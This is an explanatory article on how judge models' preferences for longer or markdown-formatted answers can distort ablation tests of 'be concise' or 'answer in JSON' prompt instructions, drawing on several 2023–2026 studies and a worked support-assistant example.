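# How length and style distort judge-model scores of answers written under brevity or format instructions

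## What does a judge model measure when an instruction has changed an answer's length or format?

A judge model is a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Developers use one when a question has no single correct answer that a program could check, and when human raters would be too expensive or slow. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the evaluation as whatever the judge generates from the material being evaluated combined with a context, which is usually a prompt template containing the criteria. The judge therefore reads the whole answer, including its length and headings, and nothing in the procedure limits it to judging the content. The use of judge models spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80%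 of the time, about as often as humans matched each other.

Developers often use judge models to test a single line of a prompt. That line may be a constraint instruction, which limits the answer's length or fixes its format, such as "be concise" or "answer in JSON" (a machine-readable notation of labelled fields). To test it, the developer runs an ablation, which compares outputs with and without that line.

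In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, telling the model to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. It withdrew the limit four days after shipping it. Anthropic did not state whether a judge model or an automatic test produced the 3% figure. The length of an explanation doesn't affect the result of a test that runs the code, but it may affect a judge model's score.

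Suppose a software company runs a support assistant (the example and its numbers are invented). The company adds "be concise" to the prompt, generates answers to the same 200 customer questions with and without that line, and has a judge model score each answer from 1 to 10. With the line, the average answer drops from 300 words to 120, and the mean score drops from 7.8 to 7.1. The company must now decide whether to delete the line.

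The company used single-answer scoring, in which the judge marks one answer at a time. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one, though most versions also allow a tie. Pairwise verdicts are usually summarized as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the tested answer to a fixed baseline answer. For the company, the natural baseline is the answer written without the line. Public benchmarks instead use another model's answers. AlpacaEval, described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), compares each tested model with GPT-4 Turbo on 805 instructions and averages the judge's probability of preferring the tested model. A baseline compared with itself gets 50%, so a win rate of 40% for the concise answers would show, as the fall from 7.8 to 7.1 did, that the judge rated them lower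 than the answers written without the line.

Zheng and colleagues warn that single-answer scoring may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes. The company's 7.1 therefore means little unless it is compared with another score, such as the 7.8, from the same judge using the same prompt.

Four biases recur in work on judge models:

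- Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content merits.
- Style bias is a preference for a layout when the content is the same. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tests for it by pairing plain prose with the same text in markdown, the light markup that produces headings, bold type and lists.
- Position bias is a preference for the answer shown in a particular slot, so it arises in pairwise comparison.
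- Self-preference is a preference for answers from the judge itself or its own model family, beyond their merit.

The strength of these biases varies widely from judge to judge, and the direction of the length bias also varies. Of the five judges Soumik tested, three were biased towards longer answers and one, Claude Sonnet 4, was slightly biased towards shorter ones.

### From the instruction to the score

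A customer asks a support assistant whether she can get a refund on an annual plan. Without a brevity instruction, the assistant restates her question, gives the refund rule and the 30-day limit, mentions that plans bought through an app store have different terms, lists the steps under a heading, and offers further help. With the instruction, it tells her that she can get a refund within 30 days and names the menu to open.

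The short answer omits the exception for app-store purchases. If she bought her plan that way, the answer misleads her, and a lower score from the judge is correct. In this case, the instruction affects the score through content, by changing what the answer contains.

The two-sentence answer also omits the restated question and the closing offer. The user loses nothing by this, but a judge with a length bias will score the answer lower only because it is shorter. The answer also has no heading or numbered steps, since two sentences don't need them, and a judge with a style bias will lower the score for the plain layout. An "answer in JSON" instruction would affect the score mostly through layout, because it replaces headings and paragraphs with braces and field names, but it can also cut content when the fields leave no room for a caveat.

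The paths are harder to separate in a real answer than on paper. A tight word limit often forces out a fact, so some of the lost content results from the lost length. Format also affects length, since a list takes more lines than a sentence. Dubois and colleagues use a simpler model, in which a judge's verdict combines a direct effect, which reflects the quality of the response, with indirect effects that pass through features such as length. The company can use this model as a first sketch, as long as it remembers that shortening an answer can remove something the reader needed.

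Added instructions can make answers worse, regardless of how a judge scores them. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested five versions of a prompt on two small open models, with 30 test cases for each of three tasks. Stricter output-format requirements improved structured data extraction in both models. But when Commey appended generic rules to the user's prompt, one of the models, Qwen 2.5, went from passing 26 of 30 cases to passing 9 on a task that required it to answer from supplied documents and cite them. The sample is small, and the rules were not a brevity instruction. Still, a drop this large on pass-or-fail checks is a reason not to assume that judge bias explains a lower score after a prompt change.

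### Why length is a mediator here, and when it is a confounder

Much of the literature calls length a confounder of judge scores. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for combining the scores of several judges, counts verbosity and stylistic preferences among the confounders that judges share. Dubois and colleagues call length a "confounder" in their abstract and an undesirable "mediator" where they explain their method.

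Causal analysis distinguishes confounders from mediators by their order relative to the supposed cause. A confounder comes before the cause and influences both it and the outcome. A mediator comes after the cause, which changes it, and in turn changes the outcome. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) gives age as an example of a confounder, because age raises both the risk of Alzheimer's disease and the risk of death, and so distorts any simple comparison of death rates between people with and without the disease. Its example of a mediator is diet, which may carry part of the effect of socioeconomic status on heart disease.

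In the company's ablation, length is strictly a mediator, because the instruction made the answers short and no answer's length influenced whether the instruction was in the prompt. The company controlled that by running every question both with and without the instruction. Randomly choosing whether to include it for each question would work as well.

If length were a confounder, the raw difference in scores would be a wrong estimate of the instruction's effect, and the analyst would have to adjust for length. Because length is a mediator, the raw difference is a fair estimate without adjustment. Adding the instruction lowers this judge's mean score by about 0.7, give or take sampling error. It is a mistake, though, to read that drop as the answers getting worse by 0.7. Adjusting for length estimates a different effect, namely how much the score would have moved if the answers had stayed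 the same length.

MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000), in *Equivalence of the Mediation, Confounding and Suppression Effect*, point out that mediation and confounding are statistically identical, since analysts measure each by how far a relationship changes once they add a third variable. Software therefore won't flag a mix-up between them, and only knowledge of how the data came about can settle which one it is. Even a well-run ablation can leave confounders in place. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains that randomising the treatment does not randomise the mediator. Here, the company assigned the instruction line but not the answer lengths, and a hard question may lead both to a longer answer and to a lower mark.

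Length, or a habit of length, does become a true confounder under other designs. Say the company runs two assistants on different models, adds "be concise" only to the one that rambles, and then compares their scores to see what the line does. The rambling came first, it was the reason for the line, and it affects the marks. That fits the definition exactly. (If the company only wants to know which model is better, length follows from the choice of model and is a mediator again, which is how Dubois and colleagues draw it.)

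Choosing answers after the fact causes a similar problem. Suppose the company skips the experiment and compares logged answers that contain bullet lists with logged answers that don't. Long answers are more likely to contain lists and may also score higher, so a difference caused by length could look like an effect of layout. Selection can easily bias even the clean ablation. If the company discards every "concise" answer over 150 words for ignoring the instruction, it probably discards the harder questions too. The remaining short answers are then compared with answers to a harder set of questions.

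Zhao and colleagues ask whether agreement between judges is evidence of quality. Verbosity can raise two judges' scores at once, so for that question it is a common cause and "confounder" is the correct word. The word is misleading in an ablation of an instruction, because it suggests that the instruction's total effect must be adjusted for verbosity before anyone can use it.

### Three explanations for a loss of 0.7

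The company's result has at least three explanations, and each gives a different answer on whether to keep the line.

The short answers may have dropped facts that customers needed, like the app-store exception. If so, the lower score reflects a real loss of quality, and the brevity instruction should be removed or changed, though changing it may be enough. The brevity prompt that Dubois and colleagues used asked for concision "while still providing all the necessary information", and the company could also name the things that must never be cut, such as deadlines and exceptions.

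Alternatively, the short answers may have contained everything that mattered, and the judge may have scored the longer ones higher just for their length. In that case, the 0.7 is an artefact, and the company should keep the line, since its customers read 120 words instead of 300 and lose nothing. It should also stop using that judge's raw scores to make decisions about length.

The third possibility is that the answers lost facts and the judge is also biased toward longer answers, which seems likeliest for an instruction as blunt as "be concise". If lost facts lower the score by 0.1 and the judge's bias lowers it by 0.6, the instruction is probably worth keeping; if those amounts are reversed, it probably isn't. An average can also hide differences between questions. The answer to "Where do I change my password?" may lose only padding, while the answer to the refund question omits a fact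 and the omission costs somebody money. In that case, it makes sense to apply the instruction only to the first kind of question.

A judge that prefers short answers would produce the opposite error. The concise answers could leave out the app-store exception, gain a little for their brevity, and still average 7.8, so the company would conclude that the line was harmless.

More scores of the same kind would not reveal the split. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves a version of this for panels of judges. It models the panel's scores for an answer as x = uq + vc, where q is the answer's quality, c is a nuisance factor such as length, and u and v describe how strongly each judge responds to q and c. If q and c are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then u and v can be rotated into each other without changing the distribution of the scores, so even unlimited data would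 not show which direction is quality. The proof assumes a simple model without noise, and real scores have more structure. But the company has less information than a panel would provide, because it has only one judge and one difference, and any two contributions that add up to 0.7 would fit.

The company intervened when it added the line, but the line changed the answers' content, length and layout together. Shin and Sala recommend changing one thing at a time. In their method, an answer is rewritten to remove redundancy while keeping its claims and numbers, and the same judges score both versions. If the rewrite scores lower than the original, that is evidence about the judges, provided that the rewrite preserved the content.

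### Obedience, content and the reader's interest

The company also has not decided what it wants the score to measure. It might want to know whether the model followed the instruction, whether the content got worse, or whether a customer who wanted a short answer is now better served. A single mark out of 10 combines all three, and nobody has chosen how much each should count.

Checking whether an answer followed a length or format instruction hardly requires a judge model, since a program can count words or check that a reply is valid JSON. Commey divides the work this way, with automatic checks for format and the presence of citations, and human or model judgement for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. How much compliance affects the judge's score depends on whether the judge is shown the instruction. If the company shows the judge only the customer's question, a 120-word reply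 gets no credit for being brief as instructed and looks less thorough than a 300-word one.

Whether the content got worse depends on the answer's facts, steps and warnings. For the refund question, someone could list what a correct reply has to include and check both versions against the list. An answer can follow the instruction perfectly and still fail this check. The reverse also happens, when the model ignores the instruction and writes 300 accurate words.

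Whether a shorter answer serves the reader better depends on who asked for brevity, and why. A customer who types "short answer please" on her phone is expressing her own interests, which can't be inferred when a company adds the same line to reduce its bill for generated text. Commey points out that a concise answer may suit one context and be insufficient in another, so no single penalty or bonus for length can be right for everyone. A reader who wants brevity may reasonably accept a small loss of content, so finding that the content got worse does not settle whether she is worse off.

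Benchmarks have to take a position on this. Dubois and colleagues ask what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long, and they list as a limitation their assumption that people want this comparison. Someone who asked for a short answer may not want it, because the difference in length is part of the request. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) instead includes the request in the test. It adds a length limit (the length of the shortest of three strong models' answers) to each of 802 AlpacaEval prompts, and compares the tested model's answers with baseline answers that meet the limit. In the company's ablation, by contrast, the 120-word reply is compared with a 300-word reply that had no limit.

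## How strongly do judge models favour long and formatted answers?

Researchers noticed length bias in judge models almost as soon as they began using them. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues discussed it, and Saito and colleagues devoted a paper to it, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites a figure of 20–40% of variance for such effects in the 2023 literature.

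A reward model that OpenAssistant released that year, which is still used in experiments, tended to give longer answers higher scores. Developers train reward models on preference data to give each answer a single number, which then guides the training of other models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAssistant's model on the mixed prompts of a benchmark called RewardBench2. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the model ranked answers in exact order of length.

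Some studies of newer models find a strong preference for long answers, one finds almost none, and several scoring models now seem to prefer short ones. The same model can look biased in one study and neutral in another, depending largely on how the researchers chose the answers to compare.

### Padded, truncated and reformatted answers

The most direct test compares two answers that have the same content but differ in one surface feature. Soumik built such pairs from 50 questions in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following. Between April and June 2025, five judge models from 2024 or 2025 compared the answers in each pair: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

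For the length test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer to each question and then an expansion with more elaboration but no new facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178, about 2.8 times as many. Because the extra words add nothing of substance, the right verdict on an expansion pair is a tie. Soumik measures any departure from that with a signed score:

b = P(judge prefers the target) − P(judge prefers the other answer)

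The target is the longer answer in the length test and the markdown answer in the style test. A tie counts for neither side. The score runs from −1 to +1, and a judge with no preference gets 0. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 for length on 50 pairs, so the longer answer won 22 more pairs than the shorter one.

Soumik also tested whether the judges recognise an answer that is longer for a good reason. For the truncation pairs, Soumik took 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, and cut each at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length. The full answer is more complete, so it should win.

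The style test presented each of the 50 pairs of markdown and prose answers to the judge in both orders, so that a preference for one position would not be mistaken for a preference for markdown.

| Judge | Length score (50 expansion pairs) | Correct on 25 truncation pairs | Style score (markdown against prose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
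| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

With only fifty pairs, the 95% margin on a score near zero is about ±0.28 if a judge never declares a tie, and narrower if it does. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash probably did. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which is weak evidence that it prefers shorter answers.

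Soumik's summary of the main claims reports a negative length score "across all models", but three of the five scores in the paper's table are positive, and the abstract also contradicts the claim. The claim may be left over from an earlier calculation that, as Soumik acknowledges, confused an answer's slot with its length.

The expansion pairs also have a flaw. In 16 of the 50, the rewrite meant to be longer was shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and treated the longer answer as the target. About a third of the test therefore compares an original answer with a condensed one, which fairly tests preference for length but not for padding.

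The truncation results are reassuring about completeness, but on their own they are little evidence about length bias, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would get every pair right. Truncation can also leave an answer that visibly stops halfway, whereas a model told to be concise usually finishes its point. Soumik concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models favour length regardless of content quality, but the data don't fully support this, because no pair in either length test put the better content in the shorter answer.

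#### Is the preference for markdown a bias?

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. Soumik says style bias is larger than length bias in every model, but the paper's figures for Llama 3.3 are +0.40 for style and +0.44 for length. Claude Sonnet 4 had little or no preference for length and a very strong one for formatting. If the support company from the earlier example used it as a judge, the company's two-sentence refund answer might lose more marks for having no headings than for being short.

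The preference for markdown depends on the subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time, for a score of +1.00. On creative writing, their scores fell to +0.25 and 0 respectively, while GPT-4o favoured prose at −0.45. Each figure comes from only 20 verdicts on ten questions, but the pattern makes sense because numbered steps help a reader follow a calculation and don't improve a short story. Part of the preference may therefore reflect a real advantage.

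To check this, Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the style pairs and chose the version they would rather use. They picked markdown in 57% of their verdicts. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The two readers agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as they would by chance, which suggests that the choice made little difference to them.

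Soumik puts the margin of error on the human figure at about 13 percentage points either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure is far outside that range, and Llama's is just outside it. Two readers, one of them the paper's author, can't show what customers in general prefer. They also saw the headings and bullets displayed properly, while a language model receives the markup as characters in the text. The check is still good evidence that markdown influenced the Gemini judges much more than it influenced these readers.

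The style test compares only markdown with plain prose. Soumik did not test code blocks, tone, or tables on their own, and the results include no estimate for an "answer in JSON" instruction.

### Almost no correlation in 21 judges

Norman and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about length. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judges from nine providers, including newer models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For length, they used their version of MT-Bench, which has 2,391 pairs of answers, each with a human verdict. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the difference in length of the two answers and each judge's verdict.

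The correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. GPT-4o-mini had the highest value, 0.0103, and all but three judges were under 0.005. At 0.0103, a linear relationship with length accounts for about 0.01% of the variance in verdicts. Accounting for 20%, the bottom of the range cited for 2023, would require a correlation of about 0.45. Norman and colleagues recommend that people validating a judge with standard pairwise prompts stop treating length bias as a main concern.

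The disagreement with Soumik can't be due to newer models, because the 21 judges include all five that Soumik used. Llama 3.3, which had the strongest preference for length on the expansion pairs, has a correlation of 0.0011 on MT-Bench.

A better explanation is that the tests compare different kinds of answers. MT-Bench pairs answers from different models, which often differ in correctness and depth as well as length. If a judge uses length to decide only when two answers seem about equally good, length would decide a modest share of MT-Bench verdicts, and the correlation could stay low. Length would decide most verdicts on the expansion pairs, because every pair is a near-tie by design. The company's ablation is more like Soumik's test, because both answers come from the same model and often make the same main point.

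The correlation also doesn't control for quality. If longer answers in a benchmark tend to be better, a fair judge will tend to prefer them and its correlation will be positive, so a value near zero could come from a judge that penalises length. The natural comparison is the same correlation for human verdicts, but the table of bias results has no row for human raters.

Another reason for caution is that all 21 results lie within roughly half a standard error of zero. With 2,391 comparisons, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.02. The judges scored the same pairs and share much of their sampling error, which explains some of this closeness, but a coding error could also produce it. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders. If their analysis reversed only the verdict or only the length difference for the swapped pair, the two results would cancel and any consistent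 judge would appear unbiased. There is no evidence that this happened, but they don't explain in their definition of the measure how they combined the two orders. They plan to release the individual verdicts, which would let anyone check.

Norman and colleagues warn against reading the result too broadly and do not claim that length bias has disappeared under other prompts or on other tasks. They used one judging prompt and one measure of length, and they turned off or limited the reasoning that several of the newer models normally do before answering.

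MT-Bench answers are also mostly short. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, put the average at 194 tokens (word pieces), or very roughly 150 words. A low correlation on MT-Bench is therefore little evidence of how a judge would score a ten-page report.

### Reward models that mark down long answers

Fein and colleagues tested whether length outweighs correctness, which neither Soumik's pairs nor a correlation can show. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempted each problem 100 times. For each problem, the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words), then had the same model write a longer version of the correct one. These longer versions averaged 477 words, a 2.8-fold increase that happens to match the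 one in Soumik's length test.

Fein and colleagues had five reward models score the solutions and counted how often the correct solution scored higher than the incorrect one. If length made no difference, this rate would be the same for the concise and verbose versions.

| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer verbose | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
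| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

The four newer models choose correctly more often when the correct answer is concise. The 2023 model did no better than chance on answers of similar length and did well only when the correct answer was much longer, so its 83.7% is almost entirely due to length. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for wordy answers. The developers seem to have overcorrected.

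The verbose versions may simply have been worse, since a small model wrote them and could have added confusion along with the extra words. Fein and colleagues next compared each reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for verbose and concise correct answers. They used the average difference as a direction associated with length and removed it from the activations before the model calculated its reward.

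Removing the direction raised the AllenAI model's success on verbose answers from 56.2% to 75.5% but barely changed its result on concise ones, from 81.2% to 81.9%. This is hard to explain if the verbose solutions were simply wrong, and it suggests that most of the penalty in this model came from length or something closely tied to it. The explanation is less certain for Skywork Llama 8B, where the change was small, from 67.7% to 69.8%, and not statistically significant.

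The length bias measured in Skywork Llama 8B also depends on the test. The model penalised verbosity in the mathematics test, yet its rewards had a positive rank correlation of 0.27 with length on the mixed prompts of RewardBench2. Both results can hold because prompts that call for long answers may also attract better ones, which would make length and reward rise together across prompts even if the model did not favour the longer of two answers to the same question. When Fein and colleagues looked at 64 candidate answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five reward models.

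A company testing an instruction compares answers to the same question, so a correlation pooled over many questions doesn't measure what the company needs. The mathematics test is closer to that comparison, but it is also limited, because a reward model returns a number without working from written criteria, whereas a prompted judge can use them. The results are therefore a warning that a scoring model can now err in favour of brevity, but they don't show that Claude or GPT judges do.

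### Length or information?

In ordinary answers, extra words usually add information, so a judge that seems to favour length may be favouring detail. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of length and detail in models that judge answers to questions about an image.

They define length bias as the judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer minus its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the shorter one. Accuracy means agreement with the human choice between the two answers. They calculate "informativeness bias" the same way, but with pairs sorted by which answer is more detailed and helpful. GPT-4o decides this without seeing the image or considering whether the answers are right.

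In one example, a question asks for the name of a park in a picture. One answer correctly states that the picture does not show the name, while the other gives a made-up name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The judge picked the answer with the made-up name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the picture does not show the name.

Across the models and two benchmarks, informativeness bias was consistently larger than length bias. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy was 59 percentage points lower when people rejected the more informative answer than when they preferred it. The published figures imply a drop from about 85% to about 26%. Pairs where people rejected the more informative answer may be harder, since the judge has to look at the picture to get them right, but difficulty alone would at worst reduce accuracy to 50%, so GPT-4o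 was favouring the more informative answer even when it was the wrong one.

Zou and colleagues then equalised the lengths of the answers. GPT-4o's gap shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7, so much of the bias remained. Zou and colleagues call informativeness the root cause of length bias, but these results aren't enough to establish that. The gap may have shrunk because length has an effect of its own, or because equalising the lengths also removed some detail.

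This makes a low score for the company's concise answers harder to interpret, because the judge may reward a detail whether or not it is true or useful to the customer. An irrelevant paragraph about the history of the refund policy might earn credit just as the app-store exception does. It is uncertain how far these results apply to text-only judges, because the judges' weak use of the image made the problem worse.

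Judges may make a similar mistake with very long answers. Chen and colleagues collected answers averaging more than 9,000 tokens and compared judges' verdicts with those of experts. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly covered general background, with a few sentences on the actual difficulty. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scored it 9.26, compared with a human score of 5.87.

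The researchers picked this one case to illustrate a failure, so it can't show how often judges overrate long reports. A judge might also give higher marks than people do to answers of every length. Chen and colleagues checked how judge accuracy changes with length and found no general rule. On some datasets accuracy fell as answers grew longer, but on a creative-writing dataset some judges did better on the longer ones. That analysis measures how often the judge agrees with experts, and a judge can make more mistakes on long answers without preferring them.

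### Why one judge can have several length biases

The evidence gives little support for correcting every score by a single figure, such as the length bias of +0.40 that Soumik reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That figure comes from one judge comparing mostly padded answers under one prompt, and changing the judge, the answers or the prompt can change the result.

Changing the judge's prompt can be enough to make it favour longer answers. In Soumik's comparison of remedies, asking for step-by-step analysis and scores on several criteria raised GPT-4o's length bias on the expansion pairs from −0.04 to +0.28. Soumik suggests that the more elaborate prompt may make the longer answer look more thorough. A judge that is considered neutral under a short prompt may therefore favour length when the prompt adds a criterion such as completeness.

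The task also matters. Extra words in a solution to a school arithmetic problem are mostly unhelpful, while a longer answer to an open question often includes more relevant content, so the same scorer may reasonably treat length differently in the two cases. Training matters too, as the reversal between the 2023 reward model and its successors suggests, but newer models are not reliably less biased. Soumik's five judges were all in use at the same time and ranged from a clear preference for length to none. None of these studies tested the 2026 judges on expansion pairs, so their near-zero correlations don't show how they would treat two answers with the same content but different lengths.

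The scoring method could also make a difference. Soumik used pairwise comparison, as did Norman and colleagues. The support company's judge scores one answer at a time, so it has no second answer to compare for length, though it may still give higher scores to answers of a certain length. The reward models also score answers one at a time, but they are a different kind of scorer. None of these results can show how many points a 120-word customer reply loses for its length alone.

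### What to measure first in a new judge

The company should estimate that number itself before it interprets the 0.7-point loss. It needs expansion pairs made from its own customer questions, scored by the same judge with the same prompt and 1-to-10 scale as in the ablation. Results from a public benchmark are a poor substitute because the bias varies a lot with the task and the prompt.

One way to make the pairs is to have a model expand about 200 concise answers to the length of the ordinary answers without adding facts. Another is to remove repetition from the long answers, as Shin and Sala do. A program should check the word counts, which would have caught the 16 rewrites in Soumik's set that came out shorter. Someone who knows the product should read a sample, because a rewrite can easily add a fact or drop an exception.

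If the padded versions score 0.6 higher on average, the judge's bias toward length is large enough to account for most of the company's loss. If they score the same, the company should look for missing content or a change in layout. If the judge gives pairwise verdicts, the company can use Soumik's signed score instead. Going from 50 pairs to 200 would cut the margin of error on a score near zero from about ±0.28 to ±0.14, again assuming no ties.

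Some pairs should put the better content in the shorter answer, for instance by giving a wrong refund deadline in the longer one. Unlike expansion pairs, these show whether length can outweigh an error. Other pairs should put the error in the shorter answer, because a judge that penalises length could easily pick the correct answer in the first kind without noticing the error. Where the instruction changes the format, the company should also score identical content in both formats. For "answer in JSON", it should compare JSON with the usual layout, since a result for markdown may not apply to JSON.

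Norman and colleagues' checklist for validating a judge covers agreement with people beyond chance, swapping the order of the answers, at least three repeated runs, and tests on at least two benchmarks. These checks are sensible for general use, but none of them tests for length bias, so a judge could pass them all and still be unsuitable for evaluating a brevity instruction. The length test also needs repeating whenever the company edits the judge's prompt or the provider updates the model. Soumik accessed some of the judges through general model names that providers can redirect to a newer version, so a bias measured under one of those names may not apply to the model now in use.

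## When does a brevity or format instruction look harmful, and when harmless?

Once a company knows whether its judge scores short answers too low or too high, it can predict how an ablation is likely to go wrong. The table below shows this for the support assistant, using invented numbers. Answers written without "be concise" score 7.8 on average. Answers written with it are either just as good or omit facts worth 0.4 points. One judge subtracts 0.5 points for shortness, and the other adds 0.5.

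| | Judge that rewards length | Judge that rewards concision |
|---|---|---|
| No real loss (fair score 7.8) | 7.3, a false loss | 8.3, a false gain |
| Real loss of 0.4 (fair score 7.4) | 6.9, an exaggerated loss | 7.9, a hidden loss |

All four scores are wrong, but they don't all lead to a wrong decision. A company that sees 7.3 will probably delete a harmless instruction, and one that sees 7.9 will keep an instruction that leaves facts out of its customers' answers. A company that sees 8.3 will rightly keep the instruction, but it may then shorten the answers further in the hope of another gain. A score of 6.9 correctly signals harm but exaggerates it, which matters if the company is weighing quality against cost. It might accept a loss of 0.4 in return for cutting 60% of the words, but refuse a loss of 0.9.

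The table leaves out the possibility that brevity makes the answers better. If the concise answers deserved 8.2, the judge that rewards length would give them 7.7, and a real improvement would look like slight harm. The table also assumes that a judge's bias simply adds to its score for the content, but length may affect scores more when two answers are about equally good.

### Win rates that rise with the word count

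Large apparent losses are easy to produce. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues added one of two lines to the prompts of six models and recorded the raw win rates on AlpacaEval. The "concise" prompt began "Be as concise as possible while still providing all the necessary information", and the "verbose" prompt was "Answer with as much detail as possible." These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models:

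| Model | Concise prompt | No added line | Verbose prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers are the benchmark's baseline, so its middle figure is 50% by definition. Adding one line to the prompt lowered its score by 27 points when the line asked for concise answers and raised it by 14 when the line asked for verbose ones. Claude 2.1 with the verbose prompt scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo with the concise one, although GPT-4 Turbo scored far higher when neither model had an added line.

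Alpaca 7B's win rate hardly changed, because it loses almost every comparison at any length. The support company compares its assistant with itself, so its win rate starts at 50%, as GPT-4 Turbo's did, and can change much more. A judge's modest preference for length could therefore look like a collapse in quality.

Reward models show a similar pattern. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval questions concisely (only the most crucial points), without restriction, and in detail (every relevant aspect). Ten reward models gave the concise answers a mean score of 1.16, the unrestricted ones 3.23 and the detailed ones 4.09. Each model has its own scale, so the averages have no natural unit, but all ten ranked the three sets in the same order.

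In nine of the ten, shortening the answer lowered its score more than adding detail raised it. The average drop was 2.1 points and the average gain 0.9. This could be because the concise answers dropped important facts while the detailed ones added less important ones, but a length bias that levels off as answers grow would produce the same pattern.

Neither result shows bias on its own, since the longer answers may have contained more information. Dubois and colleagues' concise prompt asked for all the necessary information, but the win rate doesn't measure whether the models supplied it. Hu and colleagues' prompt asked for less, and human raters in their study also preferred the baseline to GPT-4's concise answers in most comparisons, so the judge's low marks may be partly fair.

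Hu and colleagues argue that judges reward information and that length matters mainly because longer answers carry more of it. One of their tests pasted three copies of GPT-4's answer together. This tripled the length without adding any information, and the win rate fell below 50%. They also told GPT-4 to keep its answers within five different word ranges and compared the results with the usual baseline, which averages 364 words:

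| Average length of the answers | Raw win rate |
|---|---|
| 146 words | 20.7% |
| 355 words | 47.3% |
| 541 words | 62.6% |
| 708 words | 71.2% |
| 913 words | 67.0% |

The win rate rose until the answers were about twice as long as the baseline and then slipped, so this judge did not reward length without limit. The tests don't rule out a real length bias, though, because an answer pasted three times looks like a malfunction, and even a judge biased toward long answers may reject it. Padding that reads naturally is a harder test, and some of the judges Soumik tested on it preferred the padded answers.

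Another weakness is that Hu and colleagues' measure of information can rise when an answer adds material the reader doesn't need. The measure is conditional entropy, or how much the answer contains that the question does not already determine. In one of their examples, a user asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred a redundant answer several hundred words long, while people preferred the shorter baseline answer. A brevity instruction that removed the redundant words would have looked harmful if GPT-4 were the judge and helpful if people were.

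These experiments used judges and reward models from 2024 or earlier. The newer reward models in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test scored padded solutions lower, so current judges and reward models might rank concise, ordinary and detailed answers in a different order.

### The length limits in Claude Code

The opposite error, in which a harmful instruction looks harmless, can occur even with an unbiased judge. Anthropic introduced its length limits for Claude Code because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write a lot, which the company says makes it better at hard problems but also produces more output tokens. The added line limited final responses to 100 words and told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". A tool call is a step in which the assistant runs a command or opens a file.

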